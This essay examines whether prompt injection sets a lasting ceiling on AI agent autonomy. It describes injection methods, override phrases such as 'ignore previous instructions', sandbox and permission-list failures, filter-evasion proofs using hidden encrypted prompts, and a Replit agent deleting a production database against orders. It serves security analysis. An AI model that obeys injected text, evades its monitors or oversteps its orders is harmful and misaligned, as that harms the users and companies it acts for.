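# Does unpreventable prompt injection set a lasting limit on the autonomy of AI agents?

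## What prompt injection is and why agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is a weakness of software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Text in a model's input can make the model act for whoever wrote that text, against the wishes of the software's user or developer. The text can be in an email, a web page or a shared document, and its author needs no access to the model. Security researchers have known of the problem since 2022 and have found no complete fix.

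The weakness matters most for agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out, such as a request to search a mailbox, run code or send money. An agent's autonomy is the range of consequential actions it may take without a person's approval, where an action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent or sends data out. Because the weakness has no remedy, some security specialists conclude that agents can never safely have full autonomy. Whether they are right depends first on where the weakness comes from.

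An AI office assistant might read an employee's email, consult the company's private files and pay travel refunds. Suppose it receives an email that requests a refund and says the department head has approved it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email like this. The assistant should pay if the claim is true, but if it is false, paying would give the company's money to whoever wrote the email.

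### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the sequence and computes again. Whatever the model is to take into account has to be somewhere in the sequence. For the office assistant, the sequence opens with the developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, which might include the rule that refunds need the department head's approval. The employee's request comes next: deal with this morning's refund claims. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe what happens in an agent as a loop, which for the assistant runs roughly like this:

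1. The agent receives the developer's and the employee's prompts.
2. It may fetch background material, here the company's travel policy.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do.
4. The model generates a tool call, consisting of the name of a tool and its parameters: open the inbox.
5. Ordinary software executes the call.
6. The result, in this case the full text of the emails, joins everything else in the agent's context memory, and the loop returns to step 2.

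On its second pass, the model computes the next tool call from a sequence that holds the developer's rule, the employee's request and a stranger's email. The email is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's user or developer could have written. A conventional program would take these inputs through separate interfaces. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent has only separators between them, and a separator is also text in the sequence. It marks where the email starts but cannot stop the email from influencing what the model does next.

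To make the separators more effective, developers of current models wrap text in tags that name its role (system, user, tool output and so on). They also train the model to rank system prompts above user messages and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. This ranking is a learned tendency, and no software checks that the model follows it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far models rely on style rather than role tags to identify the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about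 gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the figure was 83%. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, it was 85% again, and the same passages scored only 2% as user text. The scores depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on the tags. Across several models, text that sounded like a user but was inside tool tags scored no more than about 20% as tool output.

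A probe shows what a classifier can read from a model's internal state, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. But the probe scores also tracked behaviour in 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection by recognising where the text came from or by matching it to attacks it met in training. Recognising the source would work on wordings that nobody has tried yet. Matching would work much less well on them, but Ye and colleagues think that present defences rely mainly on it.

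### From a trick on GPT-3 to indirect injection

Preamble, a company, first reported prompt injection to OpenAI in private. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says it told OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that a sentence added to a classification task could override the task. Branch, Cefalu and colleagues published the finding that September in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (2022). The sentence they added was an instruction to ignore previous instructions and give a different label. They also tried 40 such prompts on three smaller models. BERT gave the false label in 42.5% of cases, and RoBERTa and ALBERT each did so in 67.5%. These three models fill in missing words and were not trained to follow instructions, so the figures probably show how strongly nearby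 text sways a prediction rather than how well the models obey instructions.

Prompt injection came to public attention through examples that Riley Goodside posted on 11 September 2022. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits him with the public release. In his examples, GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to disregard the task and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the result was the same. A day later, the developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He soon added a real case to the post, in which Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot, built to chat about remote work, to announce that it would overthrow the president.

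In all of these cases the attacker typed directly into the application, which is called direct injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker can be someone other than the user. Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, followed instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. In this kind of attack, called indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions where a model is likely to fetch them when someone else asks an ordinary question. The paper already discussed assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages. Its demonstrations, on Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

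As Willison uses the term, a jailbreak is an attempt to get past the safety rules that a developer trained into a model, for instance to extract advice that the model would normally refuse to give. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) objected to mixing the two terms. By his definition, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of threats, the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks.

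The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. The employee with the refund claims isn't trying to rob the company, so vetting the employee wouldn't prevent the attack. Direct injection is still a risk for agents that serve the public, such as a customer-service agent that can issue credits. But an agent that works autonomously for hours through other people's emails and web pages mostly faces indirect injection.

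### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a website looks up users by name. A carelessly written program builds the query by taking a command to select the user with a certain name and appending whatever the visitor typed. The database receives a single string and must parse it to separate commands from values. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command ends the value early, and the database runs the command. In Willison's example, the command deletes the whole table of users.

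Programmers have a reliable solution, the parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and the database fixes the command's structure before it receives the name. The program sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value. Some database drivers get the same effect by neutralising the special characters in the name. If the visitor types a command, the database looks for a customer with that text as a name and finds none.

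Willison at first hoped for a model that would accept instructions through one channel and data through another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and that text in the input field could still hijack it. Separate fields do not help if the model receives their contents as a single sequence. Goodside proposed putting the text to be translated in quotation marks and escaping any marks inside it, much as a database driver would. Someone soon found a text that got through anyway. A database parser interprets quotation marks by a fixed rule, but in a prompt they are more tokens, which the model may or may not weigh as the developer intended. Four days after naming the problem, Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.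 By April 2023 he was calling the two-channel solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison between the two dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries work against SQL injection because a database handles commands and values as different kinds of thing. He writes that inside a language model there is only ever the "next token". Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right source, mark the data as data or scan for suspicious text, but each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He therefore suspects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

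The refund email also differs from the database case in how much the untrusted text has to influence. A customer's name never needs to decide which command the database runs, so nothing useful is lost by making that impossible. But the email has to affect what the assistant does, because it contains the details of who wants money, how much and on what grounds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that a defence that removed this influence entirely would also make the assistant ignore genuine approvals. So even with a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query, the assistant would either be useless for this job or have to act on what strangers tell it.

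### The confused deputy

Security engineers have a second comparison that fits better. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the engineers had given it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the company's billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

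No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's colleagues first let programs choose between two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the debugging file with the request, but has none for the billing file and so cannot direct the compiler to it.

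The office assistant is a deputy in this sense: it has authority to spend the company's money, and it takes some of its direction from email. Hardy's solution worked on the compiler because a compiler is fixed code, so a programmer can find the line that writes the debugging output and specify which authority applies there. A language model has no such line, since the same computation reads the stranger's email and decides whether to pay, whom and how much. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, unlike the classical kind, which engineers can repair. His description covers the model, not how much authority the surrounding software gives it to misuse.

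### From a wrong answer to a payment

Suppose first that the company uses a chatbot that can only answer questions. The employee pastes in the refund email and asks what to do, and the chatbot replies that the department head has approved the claim and that it should be paid. The reply may be wrong, but no money has moved. The employee may know that the department head has been on leave all week, or may call to check. An employee in a hurry may pay without checking, but a person who knows things that are not in the email has had a chance to stop the payment.

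If the same model has a payment tool, the same error can lead to a payment. The model generates a call with the sender's account number and the amount, and the payment software confirms that the assistant has permission to make payments. As with the compiler, every component works as designed, but the permission check doesn't detect that the only reason for the payment is a sentence written by the person who receives it.

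A hijacked assistant with access to private files can also send their contents to an outsider. Because the agent works in a loop, the output of a manipulated step becomes part of the context for the next one, so an injection can affect later steps. Greshake and colleagues also warned that injected text could persist in an assistant's memory across sessions, or spread from one mailbox to another through an assistant that both reads and sends mail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel told that year's conference that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real-world actions.

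The refund email bears little resemblance to Goodside's examples, because it contains no command to ignore anything. Training or a filter might well catch a cruder attack, such as a hidden order to pay at once. But the email's claim of approval is an ordinary office sentence that an honest colleague would write in exactly the same words. David C tells designers that the possible damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the office assistant, that means a stranger with full access to the employee's mailbox, the company's private files and the account that pays the refunds.

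## The argument from unremovable injection to a limit on autonomy

If a stranger's email can take over an assistant's mailbox, files and payments, the company has a good reason to give the assistant less power today. The claim that agents will always need such limits is much stronger, but commentators often move directly from the first claim to the second. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, said this raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* went further and suggested that injection could be a "showstopper" for agents that act on their own online.

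Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. For any language model that reads untrusted content, there is some text that will fool it.
2. Nobody can contain a fooled agent (limit the harm it can do) without removing the abilities that made it useful.
3. For some actions, the residual risk, meaning the expected harm that remains after all defences are in place, is too high to accept.
4. Premises 1 to 3 will stay true as technology changes.

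Therefore agents' autonomy has a lasting ceiling, which is the most autonomy they can have without exceeding a stated level of acceptable risk.

The conclusion fails if any one of these premises is false. If someone trained a model that no email could fool, injection would be no reason to keep the refund assistant from paying claims on its own. Or suppose emails still fool the model, but the payment software sends money only to bank accounts that payroll has on file. The assistant could still do its job. At worst, an email would trick it into paying a colleague who was owed nothing, and the company could ask for the money back.

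Even if neither of these is possible, a false claim might get through only once in fifty thousand emails and cost the company €80. The company would probably write off the loss, as shops write off some shoplifting. And if every defence fails today but someone invents a safer kind of model in ten years, injection does limit autonomy, but only temporarily.

The first premise alone implies nothing about autonomy, because a fooled chatbot without tools has no consequential actions to restrict. People can be fooled too. Almost any accountant would presumably pay some forged invoice, yet companies still let accountants pay invoices. OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder objects that scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to repair. This is a fair point about who is responsible, but it doesn't show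 that an agent is a worse risk than an accountant. That would require comparing how often each is fooled and how much damage results.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security specialists Schneier and Raghavan compare models with people, though without figures. They think current models are far more gullible. A fast-food worker who gets a strange request for the contents of the cash drawer will stop and ask the boss, while a model will make the decision itself. They call the missing "interruption reflex" an engineering deficiency, which suggests that engineers might be able to supply it.

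### Prevention, detection, containment and rarity

People who call prompt injection unsolved may be making any of four claims: that nobody can prevent it, detect it, contain it or make it rare enough. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

Most of the pessimistic statements are about prevention, which means stopping the model from being fooled. This includes David C's reasons for doubting that anyone will fully mitigate injection, and Schneier and Raghavan's case in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Schneier and Raghavan argue that each defence gives attackers something new to work with. Attackers can include delimiters when developers use them to mark untrusted text, claim priority when developers rank instructions, and target both models when developers add a second one as a guard.

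A defender who can't prevent an attack may still detect it. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He recommends logging what the model reads and which tools it calls. Attackers will probably need several tries, and their failed tool calls may reveal the attack even if the defender can't recognise each malicious text. This helps only if someone notices before the money is gone. Schneier on Security makes the stronger claim that an attack is indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation. That fits the refund email but not every attack. OpenAI's testers planted an email that got its browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The Decoder reports that after a security update, the agent caught the attempt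 and asked the user what to do.

Containment can work even when an injection has succeeded and nobody has noticed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. Later stages include gaining more privileges, spreading to other systems and finally doing the damage. Defenders who fail to prevent the injection can still stop the attack at a later stage.

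In practice, some containment has failed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, collected cases in its June 2026 report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, in one case the coding tool Cursor had a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. An attacker who tampered with the agent's working environment could make those approved commands do something harmful, so the list made the attack easier. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could move the boundary of the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to confine the agent.

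These flaws are serious, but they are in particular products, and OWASP still recommends containment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's advice in August 2026 was to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, described the same kinds of containment failure at Infosecurity Europe and also recommended constraining the injected agent.

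The second premise is about how much containment limits what an agent can do. The critics have a stronger case here. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the refund assistant could not pay anyone after opening a stranger's email, because strangers have no right to spend the company's money. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the solution's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

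In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three properties that together let an attacker make an agent send out private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta based a looser rule on these properties, the Agents Rule of Two, which lets an agent have two of them without human approval but not all three. The refund assistant would need a person's approval because it needs the company's files, strangers' emails and a way to reply. Even this rule may be too permissive, because Infosecurity Magazine quotes Fogel as saying that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

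The remaining question is whether successful attacks are rare enough to tolerate, which depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do. Practitioners' judgments put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 ranking of language-model risks, for the third year in a row. It would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon. The incident record therefore can't establish whether the residual risk is acceptable. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, worried about how organisations would react to so few recorded incidents, and asked whether anyone would care without headline cases of real economic harm.

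### Absolute and relative ceilings

Most people who warn about prompt injection describe a limit on autonomy that depends on the stakes, on how much a defender will spend or on current technology. Hardly any argue for an absolute limit, which would apply to an action whatever the stakes, the spending or the kind of model.

David C's limit depends on the stakes. If a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs." This test applies to each use separately, so a company might let the assistant pay train fares but keep it away from supplier invoices. His worry about the industry as a whole comes from the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and better defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave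 if developers now put language models into most applications without designing for injection.

Schneier and Raghavan think designers of agents probably face a trilemma, in which an agent can have only two of three properties: fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, because in their view AI can't be trusted to do the checking. A fast and secure one has to have narrow abilities. For a drive-through restaurant, they would choose a fast and secure model that is trained only on the language of ordering food and passes anything else to a manager. The trilemma is a rule of thumb, and they offer no proof of it. If it holds, a company could often make its agents more secure by spending more on staff time, so the limit on its agents' autonomy would depend partly on its budget.

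The fourth premise concerns whether the limit depends on current technology, and the best-known pessimists are much less certain about this than their headlines suggest. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the same essay they write that science doesn't know how much of the problem is inherent to language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. They also don't know whether anyone could build an immune model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel. Their earlier essay said only that injection might be unsolvable in today's models. In 2024 Schneier expected that some researcher would someday work out how to separate data from control, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*. Fogel, too, recommends his controls "until" models and the software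 around them can enforce firm separations of privilege. David C comes closest to calling the problem permanent, but he says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate injection, and his explanation is about how current models work.

The phrase "full autonomy" is also confusing. If it means the freedom to take every consequential action without approval, forbidding even one such action rules it out. A company that let its assistant do everything except make payments above €10,000 would have denied it full autonomy, although hardly anyone would notice the difference in daily work. The third premise is only that the risk is too high for some actions. So even if all four premises are true, the conclusion might be very modest, and its importance depends on how many useful actions carry too much risk.

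### Critics who would limit agents

Schneier (2025) wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that, as of August 2025, no agentic AI systems were secure against prompt injection, and that a case of data theft through a shared document should make people stop and think before deploying any agent. If "secure" means that no attack can succeed, the first claim may still be true, but a company choosing what to delegate also needs to know how often attacks succeed.

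Willison's limit is narrower and depends on the damage an injection could do. In June 2026 he discussed a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who had invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison agreed that training had made injection much harder, but he still wouldn't recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. His caution makes more sense for an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its records than for one that issues small refunds, where it would be odd to demand a guarantee that nobody demands of employees.

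The best-known case against full autonomy, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), hardly depends on injection. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up, and examines how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and equity. Security is one of the 14, and the paper mentions hijacking as an example of how agents could leak private data or give attackers access to other systems. Most of its other concerns, such as false information, misplaced trust and the loss of human control, would remain without injection. Its closing example, which also involves no attacker, is from 1980, when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. Agents may also need limits because of their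 own misbehaviour, as when a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite orders to change nothing, but that is a separate reason from injection.

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The refund assistant would not qualify, even if it paid every claim without asking, because its developers decided which tools it can use. It would belong one level below, among the multi-step agents. At that level and below, Mitchell and colleagues think developers can limit security problems, for instance by blocking communication with third parties. They accept semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. Someone could therefore agree with their whole paper and still let the refund assistant pay strangers.

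### Developers who reject the conclusion

OpenAI accepts the first premise, or something close to it, and still intends to build agents that people can trust with their accounts. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on websites as the user would. OpenAI concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, but it wants users to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend."

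OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker writes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, revises the text and tries again. When it finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the other safeguards. OpenAI expects this cycle to make attacks harder and more expensive over time. It is in effect relying on the third premise being false, because it is trying to make successful attacks so rare and expensive that the remaining risk is acceptable.

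For now, OpenAI limits Atlas's autonomy by designing the agent to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. The company tells users to check these requests carefully, to stay logged out of websites when the task allows it, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. The kind of trust OpenAI hopes for would not remove every limit, since companies set spending limits even for competent colleagues.

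Anthropic has gone further with its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most plans. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether the agent may take an action. Willison's account of the announcement describes two tests. In one, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and partway through each session Anthropic's contractor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. In the other, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. An Anthropic employee commented that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

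A ceiling on autonomy makes people safer only if the person who has to approve an action is likely to stop a bad one, and the four premises leave out this assumption. In the test of human reviewers, about six in seven let the dangerous command through. They were approving a stream of routine requests, and an employee who has to confirm one large payment may check more carefully. But if approvals generally work this badly, a lower ceiling would slow the agent down without making it much safer.

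The result against injection is harder to assess. Zero successes in 720 attempts is encouraging, but the attempts covered only 72 scenarios and Anthropic paid for the evaluation. Willison said he would love to believe it and asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, and Willison agreed. So an agent that resisted every injection could still run an attacker's code by mishandling a file.

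Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to passwords or keys, and Willison endorsed this advice. Neither asked for a person to approve each step. At least for coding, then, two of the most persistent critics of agent security think a contained agent can work unattended and still be worth running, which is hard to reconcile with the second premise.

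## What the mathematical impossibility proofs show

Several groups of researchers have tried to prove mathematically the first premise, that some text will fool any language model, or something like it. Unlike the record of broken defences, a proof can cover defences that nobody has invented yet. But it covers only systems that fit its assumptions, and many of these assumptions poorly describe an assistant that reads refund emails. Most of the proofs are also about a related problem, which is how to stop a model from producing harmful text for a user who wants it.

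### Rules that no program can enforce exactly

Suppose a coding agent finds a program on a web page, and a guard has to decide whether running it would delete the user's files. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a guard that gets this right for every program. The same limit applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. A perfect guard against file deletion would be able to determine whether any program would delete the user's files. For any program Q, we could write a new program that first runs Q in a closed simulation, where it can't touch any files, and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes files only if Q finishes, so we could use the guard's verdict to determine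 whether Q finishes. That would contradict Turing's result, so the perfect guard can't exist.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to chatbots that write code. A provider that wants to block malware has to judge programs by what they do, and by the theorem no filter can separate all the harmful programs from all the harmless ones. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it "does not technically apply" to real systems, but they cite the long struggle against computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

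They also gave a proof for texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to encrypt its answer, and an encrypted answer that the user can decrypt is as harmful as the plain one. Any harmless-looking output is the encoded version of something forbidden under some code, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. A filter that has to stop forbidden answers in every possible code must therefore block everything. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes. A provider can avoid this result by allowing only pre-approved inputs and outputs, but that makes the model much less useful. The attacker in this proof is the user, but the same method would presumably also help someone who had hijacked an office assistant. The assistant could hide private data in an ordinary-looking reply, and a filter on outgoing mail might miss it.

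In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard exact if it blocks every output that a policy forbids and passes every output that the policy permits. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. If there is such an algorithm, the guard can run it. Conversely, if there is an exact guard, an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the text and then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always succeeds because the model can produce any text.

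If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a finite number, an engineer could add a list of corrections and have an exact guard. A guard can still block every forbidden output, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones. This may be acceptable, since a coding agent that runs only programs from an approved list can still do useful work even though it rejects countless harmless programs.

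Many practical rules are decidable anyway, including bans on certain phrases. Any rule about outputs of limited length is also decidable, because a guard could in principle hold a complete list of the forbidden outputs, even if nobody knows how to compile it. Amer and colleagues also distinguish guards, which judge a program before it runs, from monitors, which watch its actions and can stop each one. No guard can predict for every program whether it will pay an account that payroll doesn't have on file, but a monitor can check each payment against the file just before the money goes out. A monitor works if someone can list the harmful actions and it can see and stop all of them. It doesn't help with a rule such as "never send a misleading email", because it would still have to judge whether the text is misleading.

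These proofs don't show that prompt injection is undecidable. The proof by Amer and colleagues assumes a recipient that exactly carries out any program a message describes, with unlimited time and memory. They write that being open to prompt injection is a different property. A defender could run a copy of a real assistant on each email in a simulation and see which tool calls it makes. But this would take about as much computing as the assistant itself, and most companies want a method that takes less.

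### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter can catch every hostile prompt if it runs much faster than the model. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until they have done a set amount of computing.

The puzzle starts with a number n, which is the product of two secret primes. The solver takes another number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. Cryptographers assume that there is no quicker way for someone who doesn't know the primes, and that using many computers at once doesn't help. The sender, who chose the primes, has a shortcut. In a toy version with the primes 3 and 11, n is 33. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and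 16. Someone who knows the primes can subtract one from each and multiply the results to get 2 × 10 = 20, divide 2¹⁰ by 20 to get the remainder 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With huge primes and millions of squarings, this saves the sender an enormous amount of work.

An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random digits, which would be conspicuous in a prompt, so the attacker hides them in the choice of words. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each next word. The attacker has a simple language model write an innocent prompt but replaces the random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The prompt reads like any other from that model. A filter could tell the difference only by solving the puzzle, which it is too slow to do.

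The target model has enough time, but it must also reconstruct the digits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it, which ordinary assistants are not known to do. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this, which their pseudocode calls "MaliciousLLM". They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, such a model and attacker exist. The theorem doesn't cover every model or show that any model now in use can be attacked this way.

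Ball and colleagues grant that their model's behaviour may be "contrived", but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They mention a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a good reason to distrust a company that promises a filter that uses little compute and works for any model. But the theorem is of very little use for judging how well a filter protects the refund assistant.

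Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters but assume more cooperation from the model. For example, if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time fails. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that inspect the model's outputs, for which they construct both the model and the standard of harm. Under that standard, an output counts as harmful when it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful message inside.

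Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they prove only that no such filter works for every possible model. Their main theorem doesn't apply if the filter has as much computing time as the model. They argue that anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful might as well use it instead of the model. This makes sense if the model itself is suspect, as they assume. However, a company that trusts its model but not its incoming emails may still want another equally powerful model to check the emails.

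### Rewriting the input

A defence can also rewrite a suspicious text into a safe one. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rewriter cannot be continuous, leave every safe input unchanged and make every output safe at once. A rewriter is continuous if very similar inputs get very similar rewrites.

The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose every prompt is a point between 0 and 1, and its position is also its risk. Prompts below 0.5 are safe and the rest are not. The rewriter has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and every other number below 0.5 unchanged. These numbers get as close to 0.5 as anyone likes, so because the rewriter is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is unsafe, so the rewriter has let through a prompt that it should have changed. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions if the space of prompts is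 all in one piece, so that the safe region has an edge where it meets the rest.

The failure may be tiny. For example, a rewriter could leave prompts with a risk score up to the threshold of 0.5 unchanged and reflect higher scores around it, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This rewriter is continuous and changes no safe prompt, and it fails only where the risk equals the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the theorem is "true but harmless" if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign. A designer could ensure this by making the threshold stricter than necessary.

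A stronger theorem in the same paper shows that a whole region of prompts can remain unsafe. It requires the risk to rise steeply enough at the edge of the safe region that G > ℓ(K + 1). G is the slope of the risk across the edge, K is the largest factor by which the rewriter can stretch the distance between two inputs, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the risk changes between an input and its rewrite. For the reflecting rewriter, all three are 1, so G is less than ℓ(K + 1), which is 2, and the theorem doesn't apply.

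Continuity is a strange requirement for text, because there is no email halfway between "approved" and "not approved", and a rewriter can treat two almost identical emails quite differently. In the ruler example, a rewriter that turns everything from 0.5 upwards into 0 makes every prompt safe, but its output jumps suddenly at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues answer that a continuous surface can be fitted to any finite set of risk measurements that includes both safe and unsafe prompts, and that their theorem applies to this surface. But the point where the rewriter fails may then lie between the measurements, where there is no actual text for an attacker to send.

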